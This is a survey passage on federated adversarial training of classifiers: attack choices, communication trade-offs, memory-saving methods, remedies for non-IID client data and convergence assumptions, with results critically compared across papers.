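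The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is among the least computationally demanding. *SAFE* uses it for brain-computer interfaces because the clients have little computing power. An update then takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. *SAFE* adds a third pass to perturb the weights. The client shifts them slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and undoes the shift. This should make the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

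A single step finds the worst point if the loss is linear across the neighbourhood, but can miss it badly otherwise. Suppose the loss along some direction rises until the perturbation reaches 0.1 and then falls. A single step of 0.25 overshoots the peak, while PGD with steps of 0.05 would end up close to it.

Training can make such misses more common, because it can reduce the training loss by distorting the loss surface so that the single step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. This is called gradient masking, and the single-step attack cannot reveal it. A trainer who uses single-step attacks to save computing time should at least test the model with a multi-step attack. *SAFE* includes PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, among its tests.

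### Training a generator to make the perturbations

PGD computes the perturbation for each input from scratch, so clients have no reason to exchange perturbations. Each client can instead train a generator, a small network that learns to produce perturbations, by gradient ascent on the loss while training the model by gradient descent. One pass through the generator replaces the n attack steps. The trainer must then decide whether the server averages the generators, as it averages the models, or each client keeps its own.

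Yashwanth and colleagues compared the two options on a task in which the language model BERT sorted bank customers' questions into 20 kinds of request. Ten clients took part in all 100 rounds, and the kinds of request were split very unevenly among them. The generator, a two-layer network, turned random noise into a perturbation of the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model.

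| Training | Worst client, clean accuracy | Mean over clients, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 34.09% | 55.56% |
| One generator shared by all clients | 34.09% | 55.60% |
| One generator per client | 38.18% | 54.50% |

Separate generators raised accuracy for the worst-off client by four points but lowered the average by one point. These accuracies were measured on unaltered inputs, so they reflect how evenly the model performs across clients and are no evidence that either generator makes it robust to perturbations.

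Both generators are also weaker adversaries than PGD. They receive noise but not the sentence, so they draw the perturbations for all inputs from the same distribution. Averaged over the noise, these perturbations cannot raise the loss more than the best fixed shift within the generator's range. A per-client generator is therefore no stronger than an adversary who adds one shift to all of a client's inputs, and a shared generator is no stronger than one who adds the same shift on every client. So a low loss against either generator does not bound the worst-case risk R(w).

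When the server averages generators, the random errors in the clients' gradients partly cancel, but this doesn't happen when each client keeps its own generator. In one of the settings that Yashwanth and colleagues analyse, this noise leaves an error in the convergence bound that no choice of step size removes. They remove it by having each client correct its gradients with a saved copy of its weights and generator, which takes an extra gradient evaluation per step. Because an absent client's generator goes out of date as the model changes, their analysis requires every client to take part in every round, which is realistic for a group of hospitals but less so for phones.

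### Local epochs and communication rounds

With a fixed amount of computation, a trainer can run many short rounds or a few long ones. For example, 60 local epochs could be 60 rounds of one epoch or 12 rounds of five. FedAvg uses long rounds because they reduce communication, but they also let the clients' models drift apart.

The drift occurs even in a model with a single weight w. Let one client's loss be w²/2 and the other's 3(w − 1)²/2. The average loss is smallest at w = 0.75, where it is 0.1875. If each client trains until it reaches its own minimum, the clients return 0 and 1, and the server averages them to 0.5, where the average loss is 0.25. More rounds don't help, because the clients return 0 and 1 every time. With one small gradient step per round, the averaged weight converges to 0.75.

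Adversarial training adds a difficulty because each client attacks its own local weights, which change during the round, while the attacker at test time attacks the averaged model. This does little harm for a linear classifier, because the worst score of a correctly labelled input, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, is a concave function of the weights. The averaged model's worst score is therefore at least the average of the clients' worst scores. No such inequality holds for deep networks, and averaging may create weak points that no client has trained on.

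Shah and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off for a fixed communication budget and non-IID data. They attributed much of the accuracy lost in federated adversarial training to the number of local epochs and proposed FedDynAT, which starts with many local epochs per round and reduces the number during training. Their results were much better on IID data. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* that Shah and colleagues reached 44% robust accuracy with central training and a comparable figure with five federated clients. Zizzo and colleagues also found their results sensitive to the amount of local computation per round.

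Long rounds have less of an advantage in adversarial training than in ordinary federated learning, because the attack makes computation much slower while the message to the server stays the same size. For an image model with 292 million weights, *Lorica* reports about 750 seconds for one local epoch of adversarial training on a fast graphics card and 50 seconds to send the weights over a fast local network, so using fewer rounds would save little time. Over a home connection that uploads ten megabits per second, however, sending the same weights at four bytes each would take about 16 minutes, longer than the epoch.

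### Training a large network in pieces

Robust models need to be large, and many clients have too little memory to train one. Tang and colleagues compared a small network with one that needs five times as much memory. On CIFAR-10, the larger network raised clean accuracy from 66.57% to 79.74% and robust accuracy from 54.33% to 56.76%. On Caltech-256, which has 256 classes of larger photographs, clean accuracy rose from 25.64% to 46.56% and robust accuracy from 13.49% to 19.76%. A device with too little memory can still train the large network by swapping data between memory and disk, but it must repeat these slow transfers at every PGD step.

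FedProphet cuts the network into modules and trains them one after another. The first module gets a temporary output layer so it can learn to classify images by itself. Once it converges, the clients freeze it and use its outputs, or features, as the inputs of the second module. Training VGG16, an image network from 2014, normally takes 302 megabytes of memory. FedProphet divides it into seven modules so that a client with 60 megabytes can take part.

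From the second module on, the client perturbs features instead of pixels, so it needs a perturbation radius for the features. Suppose a change of at most 8/255 in the image changes the first module's features by at most ε₁. If the second module withstands every input change up to ε₁, the two modules together withstand the change in the image. The same argument extends to the whole chain of modules.

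To keep the change in the features small, FedProphet adds a penalty to the loss, μ/2 times the squared length of the feature vector. This makes the loss strongly convex in the features, so it curves upwards in every direction. Let c be the most that an attack on the module's inputs can raise its loss, and let g be the length of the loss gradient with respect to the features. An attack that changes the features by a distance r raises the loss by at least μr²/2 − gr. Since the rise is at most c, solving for r gives

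$$r\;\le\;\frac{g}{\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu}+\frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}$$

This limit is weak for the small penalties that work in practice. For μ = 10⁻⁵, c = 0.1 and g = 0, it allows a change of length 141. Penalties up to 10⁻⁵ made little difference to the measured robustness, and penalties of 10⁻⁴ or more could make training diverge.

Tang and colleagues also found that the radius required by the argument is too large to train with. They instead use a fraction of the average feature change that the clients' attacks produce, and they raise or lower this fraction when the ratio of clean to robust accuracy moves more than 5% from its value for the previous module. The chain argument explains the design but doesn't guarantee the robustness of the trained network, so the evidence for that robustness comes from testing the network with attacks.

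On CIFAR-10, FedProphet reached 77.79% clean accuracy and 59.22% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 79.74% and 56.76% for end-to-end training of the same network. The experiment used 100 clients, ten per round, with most of each client's data from two of the ten classes. FedProphet was between 1.9 and 10.8 times as fast as end-to-end training that has to use the disk, depending on the data and the mix of devices.

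On Caltech-256, the method's robust accuracy was 19.74% with a balanced mix of devices, almost the same as for end-to-end training (19.76%), but 14.93% when most devices were weak. The method also relies on stronger clients with spare memory to train several modules at once, as long as this takes no longer than training one module on the slowest device. When clients did not train extra modules, clean accuracy on Caltech-256 with the balanced mix fell to 14.67% and robust accuracy to 7.93%.

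### Training only adapters or prompts

Many trainers now start from a large pretrained model and freeze most of its weights. They can then change what a frozen layer does by adding an adapter, a small set of new weights. *Lorica* multiplies two thin matrices, one fixed and one trainable, and adds the product to a frozen weight matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and an adapter of rank 4, the client trains 4,000 numbers instead of a million.

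In a non-federated test on CIFAR-10, *Lorica* compares adapters with adversarial training of the full model. On an image model with 292 million weights, the adapters had 1.15 million. They reduced memory use from 11.43 to 3.32 gigabytes, raised robust accuracy slightly, from 62.18% to 62.98%, and raised clean accuracy from 70.66% to 75.94%. Time per epoch fell by only 31%, because every attack step still passes through all the frozen layers. Small models may not benefit, since on ResNet18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights, the adapters lowered robust accuracy from 54.36% to 46.73%.

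The savings in communication are much larger. In the federated version, clients send only their adapters, which cuts the upload time for the largest model from 50 seconds to 0.8. Each client keeps its own final classification layer and retrains a few layers on clean data after the federated rounds, so each ends up with its own model rather than sharing a single one.

With 15 clients and a medium-sized model, *Lorica* reports 57.52% robust and 60.83% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. FedAvg with PGD training had 42.50% robust and 39.25% clean accuracy, so it did better on attacked inputs than on clean ones. Worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy if the adversary may leave an input unchanged. The FedAvg model's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 39.25%, and the attack failed to find the worst points. This makes it hard to say how much of *Lorica*'s 15-point advantage in robust accuracy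 is real.

Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and trains a few extra vectors, called prompts, that are fed to the model along with its normal input. *FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to CLIP, a pretrained model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Each client uses only three PGD steps per batch. In the main tests, each client has ten classes that no other client has, with eight images of each. Its attacks during training therefore explore only the boundaries between those classes, but at test time the attacker can push an image towards any class. To address this, FedAPT gives every client a summary of all the clients' class names, and a small shared network uses this summary to produce the prompts for the image side of the model.

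After training on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, FedAPT had 28.36% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, while the best of five other prompt-tuning methods had 19.60%. The radius was 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, FedAPT's accuracy was only 15.63%. Its advantage over the other methods disappeared when every client had images of all 1,000 classes, which supports the explanation that missing classes cause the problem.

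### Early and recent robust accuracies

The CIFAR-10 figures show how far results have moved since 2020. All four rows report accuracy under PGD.

| Work | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, 2020 | One shared network, 51 clients | 70.29% | 35.59% |
| Tang and colleagues, end-to-end training | Shared VGG16, 100 clients | 79.74% | 56.76% |
| Tang and colleagues, FedProphet | Shared VGG16 in seven modules, 100 clients | 77.79% | 59.22% |
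| *Lorica*, 2025 | Pretrained transformer with adapters, one model per client, 15 clients | 60.83% | 57.52% |

The largest jump in robust accuracy, from 35.59% to 56.76%, came without a new federated method. Tang and colleagues use Zizzo and colleagues' algorithm as their end-to-end baseline, with the same radius of 8/255, but their test attack takes twice as many steps and their clients have more uneven data. The choice of network and a better training set-up probably explain most of the gain. The end-to-end model still reached 55.01% under AutoAttack, so its robustness is not specific to PGD.

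*Lorica*'s figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because each client has its own model, tested on data that resemble that client's training data. The best shared model in the table still misclassifies about four in ten attacked images.

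## Adjusting the training when clients hold different data

When clients hold different mixes of classes, their local models drift apart during a round, and adversarial training can increase the drift. The averaged model then loses clean accuracy, robust accuracy or both. Remedies change the loss each client minimises, the weights the server uses for averaging, or the data and statistics clients share.

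### Why local attacks pull the models apart

Suppose each input is a single number x. On every client, inputs of class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 1, and inputs of class −1 follow one with mean −1, both with standard deviation 1. Client A has 90% of its examples in class +1, and client B has 90% in class −1. The boundary with the fewest errors on A's data is at x = −1.10, because misclassifying examples of the rare class adds few errors overall. For B it is at x = +1.10.

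Now let an adversary move each input by up to 0.5. The worst perturbations bring the two means to 0.5 and −0.5, and the best boundaries move out to −2.20 and +2.20. In general, if π₊ and π₋ are a client's class shares and ε is below 1, the best boundary is at

$$x=-\frac{\log(\pi_+/\pi_-)}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The perturbation makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the share of each class in a client's data has more effect on the client's decision boundary. In this example, adversarial training doubles the distance between the two local boundaries. On client A, accuracy on unaltered inputs from the rare class falls from 46% to 12%.

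Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in image classifiers. They argue that unbalanced local data produce unbalanced adversarial examples, which are harder to fit than clean ones, so the local decision boundaries become more biased. On a client they picked at random, clean and robust accuracy were both lower for rarer classes.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, measured client drift, the distance between a client's weights and the averaged weights. Drift grew with the radius used in training, and so did the drop in the shared model's robust accuracy between its best epoch and its last. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 6.3 points at a radius of 2/255, 11.2 at 4/255 and 13.1 at 8/255. These results are consistent with drift causing the drop but do not prove it, since adversarial training on pooled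 data can also lose robust accuracy late in training through overfitting. In their comparison, however, a centrally trained model kept more of its robust accuracy.

### When averaging preserves robustness

Drift is not always harmful. In the one-dimensional example, adversarial training gives the two clients the scores x + 2.20 and x − 2.20. Averaging the weights gives the score x, whose boundary at 0 is best for balanced data. However, client A's robust accuracy on its own data falls from 90% to 69%, because the averaged model no longer uses A's class shares.

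For linear models, the earlier result about worst scores extends to the loss. With the perturbation held fixed, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of w. The maximum of convex functions is convex, and so is their average, so the worst-case risk Rᵢ(w) on client i's data is convex too. If the server gives client k's weights wₖ a share pₖ in the average, then

$$R_i\Big(\sum_k p_k w_k\Big)\;\le\;\sum_k p_k R_i(w_k)$$

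So the averaged model's robust loss on any client's data is at most the mean of the local models' robust losses on those data. For example, on the input (0.4, 0.2) with label +1 and ε = 0.1, one client's weights (2, −1) have a worst-case loss of 0.554, and another's weights (−1, 2) have a loss of 0.854. The averaged weights (0.5, 0.5) have a loss of 0.598, which is below the mean of 0.704 but above the first client's 0.554. The guarantee is therefore weak for a client whose data the other clients' models handle badly.

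For deep networks this inequality can fail. Suppose two clients each have a network with two hidden units, and each unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. On one client the units have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. On the other client the same two units are in the opposite order. Both networks give an input x the score x. For an input of 3 with label +1 and a radius of 1, the worst score for either network is 2, with a loss of 0.127. But averaging their weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network gives every input a score of 0, with a loss of 0.693.

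FedAvg avoids this particular failure because all clients start the round from the same weights. How far they may move before averaging becomes harmful depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose that adding (κ/2)‖w‖² to the loss would make it convex in w for every permitted input. Applying the argument for linear models to this sum gives

$$R_i(\bar w)\;\le\;\sum_k p_k R_i(w_k)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_k p_k\|w_k-\bar w\|^2,\qquad \bar w=\sum_k p_k w_k$$

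The extra term is κ/2 times the average squared client drift. For a linear model, κ is zero. For a real network, nobody knows κ, and it may be very large, so the inequality does not provide a usable guarantee. It does show that keeping the local models close together and making each one robust on the other clients' data can help the averaged model.

### How much accuracy non-IID data cost

Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. For the non-IID runs, they split each class among the clients in random, unequal shares. With FedAvg and PGD training, clean accuracy fell from 57.99% on IID data to 46.84% on non-IID data, and robust accuracy, averaged over four attacks, fell from 31.95% to 26.79%. Replacing FedAvg with FedProx, FedNova or Scaffold, which are designed for uneven clients, changed robust accuracy on non-IID data by less than one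 percentage point.

Changing the adversarial loss helped clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. TRADES trains on clean inputs and penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed inputs. It lost only 4 points of clean accuracy on the non-IID data but 5.9 points of robust accuracy.

These figures do not show whether ordinary training would have lost less accuracy, but another comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes it. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training lost 17.7 points of clean accuracy when the data became non-IID, while four kinds of adversarial training lost between 22 and 43.5 points. PGD training lost the most, falling from 58.75% to 15.27%. This was a much larger drop than in the first comparison, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD training lost slightly less clean accuracy than ordinary training, 3.1 points against 3.9,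 but its accuracy under PGD attack fell by 11 points.

Later studies found losses of similar size. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025), each client held only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 66.23% to 26.67% and robust accuracy from 51.51% to 24.54%. In *RobQFL* (2025), a study of federated learning with quantum models, sorting the data by class roughly halved robustness compared with IID data.

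### Giving more weight to inputs near the boundary

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, DBFAT, changes the loss on each client. Let f be the local model and g the shared model that the client received from the server. For an input x with perturbation δ, the client minimises

$$\rho\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\|\,g(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The KL term pulls the local model's predictions on attacked inputs towards the shared model's predictions on clean ones. This should limit drift, because the shared model has learned from clients with other classes.

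The weight ρ is larger for inputs closer to the decision boundary. For each input, the client counts the PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify it, divides that count by the total for the batch, and subtracts the result from 1. If three inputs need 1, 4 and 5 steps, their weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

In a large batch, this formula gives all inputs nearly the same weight. In a batch of 100 inputs that need five steps on average, an input that needs one step gets a weight of 0.998 and an input that needs ten gets 0.98. Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed the weighting, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.9, more than when they removed the KL term. The formula makes such a large effect hard to explain unless the batches were very small.

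On non-IID CIFAR-10, DBFAT reached 52.24% clean accuracy and 21.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best of the four other adversarial methods had 48.23% and 19.43%. On IID data, DBFAT reached 72.21% and 24.25%, so it reduces the accuracy lost to uneven data but leaves much of that loss. The coefficient β also needs tuning for each dataset. On MNIST, average robust accuracy was 53.22% with β = 1.5 but 26.64% with β = 4.

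### Correcting for each client's class shares

In *CalFAT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) directly address differences in how common each class is across clients. They assume that the clients differ only in this respect, so that pictures of dogs have the same distribution on every client. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given picture shows a dog still differs between clients. Cross-entropy training fits these probabilities, so it drives the clients' models towards different weights.

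CalFAT puts the class shares into the loss, so that the model does not have to learn them. Let π(y) be the share of class y on the client, plus a small constant that keeps it above zero, and let f(x, y) be the model's score for class y. The loss on a perturbed input is

$$-\log\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{f(x+\delta,y)}}{\sum_{c}\pi(c)\,e^{f(x+\delta,c)}}$$

At the start of each round, the client computes its class shares. It then uses PGD to find the perturbation that moves the corrected prediction furthest from its value on the clean input, and updates its weights using the loss above. The server averages the models as usual, and the shared model predicts from the uncorrected scores.

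In the one-dimensional example, the correction supplies offsets of +2.20 for client A and −2.20 for client B, so both clients learn the score x and place their boundaries at 0. The correction also protects classes that a client lacks. Ordinary training lowers these classes' scores on every input, but with the correction, these classes contribute so little to the denominator that the loss barely affects their scores.

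Chen and colleagues prove that, as the clients' data grow without limit, the variance of the local weights goes to zero under the corrected loss but approaches a positive constant under the ordinary loss. The proof assumes that each client finds the best weights and that those weights are unique. Uniqueness fails for deep networks because different weights can compute the same function, as in the network with two hidden units. The assumption that all clients have the same distribution within each class is also doubtful for adversarial examples, because each client computes them from its own model.

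The tests split the data very unevenly among five clients. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, CalFAT raised clean accuracy from 46.96% for plain PGD training to 64.69%, and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 26.74% to 31.12%. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, accuracy rose only from 22.47% to 22.91%. With the larger ResNet-18, CalFAT's advantage under PGD was much bigger, 47.85% against 30.04%, but a PGD result isn't enough to tell whether that advantage would hold under AutoAttack.

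On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, plain PGD training never exceeded 19.55% clean accuracy, while CalFAT reached 84.15% clean accuracy and 32.57% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best alternative, a method that reweights inputs, reached 58.41% and 31.63%. Calibration therefore most clearly improves clean accuracy and training stability, and it adds almost no computation per step.

### Giving more weight to clients with low loss

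Slack federated adversarial training (SFAT), the method of Zhu and colleagues, leaves the clients' training alone and changes the average:

1. Each client trains adversarially and sends the server its weights and its adversarial training loss.
2. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data and sorts the results.
3. It multiplies the weight of the lowest few clients in the average by (1 + α)/(1 − α), rescales so that the weights sum to 1, and averages the models.

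With α = 1/6 the factor is 1.4. If the server favours one of five equal-sized clients, that client gets 25.9% of the average and the others get 18.5% each. The idea is that a high adversarial loss often means the local attack has pulled a client's model far off course, so that model should count for less in the average. When clients differ in size, the sorting can favour the client with the higher loss. For example, a client with 10% of the data and a loss of 2 ranks below one with 90% of the data and a loss of 1.

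Zhu and colleagues describe the method as minimising a lower bound on the adversarial training loss. A small lower bound does not by itself guarantee a small loss, but the gap is limited. With the weights above, the plain average of the clients' losses is at most 1.08 times the slack average. The bound in their first convergence theorem shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in this example. That factor is the sum of the slack weights before rescaling, so the smaller bound reflects a smaller objective, not faster training.

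The better evidence for SFAT is experimental. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, each of five clients held 92% of the images in two classes of its own and 2% of the images in each of the other eight. Compared with FedAvg, SFAT raised clean accuracy from 58.13% to 63.36%, accuracy under PGD from 32.56% to 37.14%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.17% to 31.66%. SFAT also had less client drift in the later rounds. On CIFAR-100, the gain under AutoAttack was only 0.2 points.

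Slack also helped when the clients used FedProx, which penalises distance from the shared weights, or Scaffold, which corrects each client's gradients for drift. Without slack, shortening local training from ten epochs per round to one did little by comparison, raising accuracy under PGD only from 32.58% to 33.18%. In training without adversarial examples, slack reduced accuracy, which supports the view that it counters a problem specific to local attacks.

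### Sharing data, perturbations and normalisation statistics

The methods so far keep all examples on the clients. Sharing some data can directly reduce the differences between clients. Dang and colleagues gave every client part of a common IID set. With 40% sharing, clean accuracy on the two-class split rose from 26.67% to 70.09%, and robust accuracy reached 54.79%. Both are higher than their results for IID clients without sharing, so some of the gain probably comes from having more data per client.

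They also report a robust accuracy of 50.17%, which they call a 43.3% improvement on CalFAT. This implies about 35.0% for CalFAT, which matches its published result under the single-step attack but not its 31.12% under PGD or 22.91% under AutoAttack. CalFAT also used no shared data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is better, but it suggests that a shared dataset, where one is allowed, helps more than a refined loss.

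In *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) propose EFAT, in which clients share perturbed inputs. The server trains a starting model on a public dataset and sends each client the model and part of the public data. Each client perturbs its public images to fool its own model and sends the perturbed images to the other clients. It then minimises the sum of its losses on its private clean data, its own perturbed images and those it received. The server averages the clients' models as usual. Each client therefore trains on attacks made against models with other class balances, without any client revealing its private images.

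On the most uneven split of CIFAR-10, EFAT raised accuracy under attack from 59.80% to 68.43% and clean accuracy from 72.93% to 75.57%. But these were black-box attacks, which the attacker computes on a different model without knowing the target's weights. That is a weak test for federated learning, where every client receives the weights. The baseline also did almost as well on the uneven split as on the even one, so the uneven data that EFAT is meant to handle did little harm in this experiment.

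*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that attacks transferred from another model tend to be slightly less effective on undefended models when the data are non-IID, because the attacker's data and the victim's differ more. Non-IID data can therefore make a model look safer against transferred attacks while making it more vulnerable to direct ones.

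Some of EFAT's gain comes from the shared data alone. In one test on digits from five sources, accuracy under attack rose from 61.78% to 78.06% when clients trained on the shared public images without perturbing them, and to 85.84% with the full method. In two of the five tests, a version that perturbed fewer of the public images matched or beat the full method.

*Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces FedRBN, a method for federations in which some clients lack the resources for adversarial training. It shares robustness through batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. Attacked inputs produce features with a different mean and spread from clean ones, so a single set of statistics cannot suit both. Suppose a feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean inputs, but mean 3 and standard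 deviation 2 on attacked inputs. A value of 3 is then normalised to 1 with the clean statistics and to 0 with the adversarial ones.

FedRBN gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, clean layers for clean inputs and adversarial layers for perturbed inputs. A client that trains adversarially adds together the losses on both kinds of input. Each client has its own normalisation statistics, which the server leaves out of the average because they reflect local data. After training, the model uses the adversarial layers. A client that trained only on clean inputs has no statistics for these layers, so FedRBN supplies them using what the adversarially trained clients have learned.

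Chen and colleagues included FedRBN in their comparison but noted that it addresses a different problem. On CIFAR-10 it had 47.80% clean accuracy and 21.33% under AutoAttack, about the same as plain PGD training. On SVHN it did much better, with 53.88% clean accuracy and 28.35% under AutoAttack, compared with 19.55% and 13.64% for plain PGD training. Neither result tests FedRBN's main purpose, helping clients that cannot run the attack.

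*Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends SFAT to the same mixture of clients, in which some train adversarially and others train normally. The variant, SFAT*, averages in stages so that the server can combine the two groups.

### The remedies compared

The table gives results on non-IID CIFAR-10. The baseline in each row is PGD training with FedAvg in the same set-up, and each arrow goes from the baseline's result to the remedy's.

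| Remedy | Clients | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBFAT | 100, ten per round | 15.27% → 52.24% | 8.63% → 21.20% |
| CalFAT | 5 | 46.96% → 64.69% | 22.47% → 22.91% |
| FedRBN, tested by Chen and colleagues | 5 | 46.96% → 47.80% | 22.47% → 21.33% |
| SFAT | 5 | 58.13% → 63.36% | 29.17% → 31.66% |

The rows can't be used to rank the remedies because their baselines differ too much. DBFAT's large gain, for example, is over a run that had almost failed. All the accuracies under AutoAttack are well below the 55.01% that Tang and colleagues' VGG16 reached on uneven data with none of these remedies. A trainer with a weak result on non-IID data would probably do better to try a larger network and a better training set-up first. It is unclear how much the remedies would add to such a model.

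### Slack or protection for the worst client

SFAT gives more weight to clients with low adversarial loss. A trainer who wants a guarantee for every client needs to give more weight to clients with high loss, because the worst-client risk falls only if the model improves on the client with the highest loss. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and two clients have the robust losses w² and (w − 1)² + 0.5. The second client's data are harder, so its loss is at least 0.5 for every w.

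| Objective | w | Client 1 | Client 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Slack, factor 1.4 for client 1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Lowest worst-client loss | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The trainer must give the second client 75% of the weight to reach the last row. Slack moves w the other way and makes the harder client's loss even higher. Slack doesn't help in this example because the losses are convex and averaging does no damage. It helps in deep networks by reducing drift.

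The three objectives also give different guarantees. If the average loss of five equal clients is 1, a single client's loss can be as high as 5, or 5.4 if the slack average is 1 instead. If the worst-client loss is 1, no client's loss exceeds 1, and neither does the loss on any mixture of the clients' data.

Zhu and colleagues tested the reverse of slack by giving less weight to the client with the lowest loss. With a factor of 0.8, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.45% to 50.45% and accuracy under PGD from 32.58% to 27.86%. With a factor of 0.6, they fell to 40.47% and 24.36%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that favouring high-loss clients, as Mohri and colleagues propose for ordinary federated learning, is the wrong approach in adversarial training.

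The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The accuracies are for the overall test set, but favouring high-loss clients is meant to help the worst-off client. A fixed factor in each round is also a crude substitute for algorithms that minimise worst-client risk, which adjust the clients' weights gradually during training. The test does show that putting more weight on high-loss clients can reduce average accuracy, and that a trainer who does so should watch for drift.

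In practice, slack does not necessarily harm the worst client. When Zhu and colleagues tested on held-out SVHN data from each client, SFAT raised the lowest robust accuracy of any client from 61.97% to 63.48%. On CIFAR-10, the favoured client changed from round to round, and each of the five was favoured about equally often, even though robust training accuracy without slack ranged from 59.35% on one client to 80.37% on another. However, a hospital with an old scanner might still have the highest loss in every round, and slack would then never favour it.

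Slack improves average robustness when high losses come from drift, but it gives no assurance for any single client. Worst-client weighting gives that assurance but usually lowers average accuracy. To tell whether drift is causing the high losses, the trainer can record each client's robust loss over several rounds. If the same client is always the worst, its data are probably harder or different, and slack is the wrong method for it.

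## Guarding against shifts that affect a whole client

An old scanner may distort every image a hospital takes in the same way, and another hospital may start using the model with a scanner unlike any that produced the training data. Several methods train against such changes by letting the adversary act on a whole client. The adversary may transform all of a client's inputs at once, shift the test data towards some clients, or move a client's whole distribution.

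### A penalty in place of a limit

Reisizadeh and colleagues call their approach FLRA, for federated learning robust to affine distribution shifts. The adversary applies one affine transformation, Λx + δ, to all of a client's inputs. Finding the worst transformation within hard limits at every training step would take too much computation on a phone, so FLRA replaces the limits with a penalty. If each of the m clients has N examples, the trainer minimises

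$$\Phi(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\Lambda_i,\delta_i}\Big\{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}L(w;\Lambda_i x_{ij}+\delta_i,y_{ij})-\gamma\|\Lambda_i-I\|_F^2-\gamma\|\delta_i\|_2^2\Big\}$$

A larger γ makes the adversary choose smaller transformations, but the same γ can produce different sizes for different models. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1), the input is (0.4, 0.2) with label +1, and the adversary can only apply a shift δ. With γ = 5, the worst shift has an ℓ₂ length of 0.09. Doubling both weights leaves the predicted labels unchanged but increases that length to 0.18. A trainer who needs robustness at a particular radius must therefore measure the transformations that the penalty produces. Reisizadeh and colleagues tried six values of γ from 0.1 to 50 and chose the one for which the sum of the worst transformations' squared sizes came closest to 10% of an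 image's average squared length.

Their algorithm, FedRobust, works as follows.

1. Each client takes one gradient step on Λᵢ and δᵢ to raise its penalised loss.
2. It takes one gradient step on its weights to lower that loss.
3. After every τ iterations, the clients send their weights to the server, which averages them and sends back the result. The transformations stay on the clients.

PGD starts a new search for every batch, whereas FedRobust can keep improving one transformation per client throughout training, because all of a client's inputs share it. This saves computation but uses memory. For CIFAR-10, the transformation's matrix Λ has 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million, which is almost as many as ResNet18 has weights.

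### The convergence theorems and their assumptions

A single step rarely reaches the worst transformation, and the weights move before the next one. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that training can still converge if the step sizes are suitable. Their theorems rest on these assumptions:

- With untransformed data, the average squared difference between a client's gradient and the overall gradient stays below a fixed number for all weights.
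- Gradients computed on random batches are correct on average and have bounded variance.
- The losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients change at most in proportion to a change in the weights or the transformation.
- The penalised loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition.

The PL condition requires the gradient of a function g to be large wherever g is far above its minimum g\*. For some constant μ > 0 and every w,

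$$\|\nabla g(w)\|^2\ge 2\mu\,\big(g(w)-g^*\big)$$

The function w²/2 satisfies this with μ = 1. A PL function need not be convex, but its gradient is zero only at a global minimum. On such a function, gradient descent with a suitable step size shrinks the gap g − g\* by at least a fixed factor per step.

The stronger theorem assumes that the PL condition holds for both players, meaning for the loss as a function of the weights and for its negative as a function of the transformations. It tracks the distance of Φ(w) above its minimum plus half the amount by which the current transformations fall short of the worst ones. With learning rate η, this total is multiplied by 1 − μη/2 at each iteration until it reaches a floor. If μη = 0.01, it takes about 460 iterations to shrink tenfold. Gradient noise raises the floor, and when τ exceeds 1, differences between clients also raise it through a term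 proportional to (τ − 1)². This agrees with Sun and Wei's finding that taking several local steps at a constant step size generally misses the true minimax point.

The other theorem does not assume the PL condition for the weights. It guarantees only that the gradient of Φ becomes small at some point during training, again down to a floor. A small gradient means training has almost stopped, but Φ itself may still be large.

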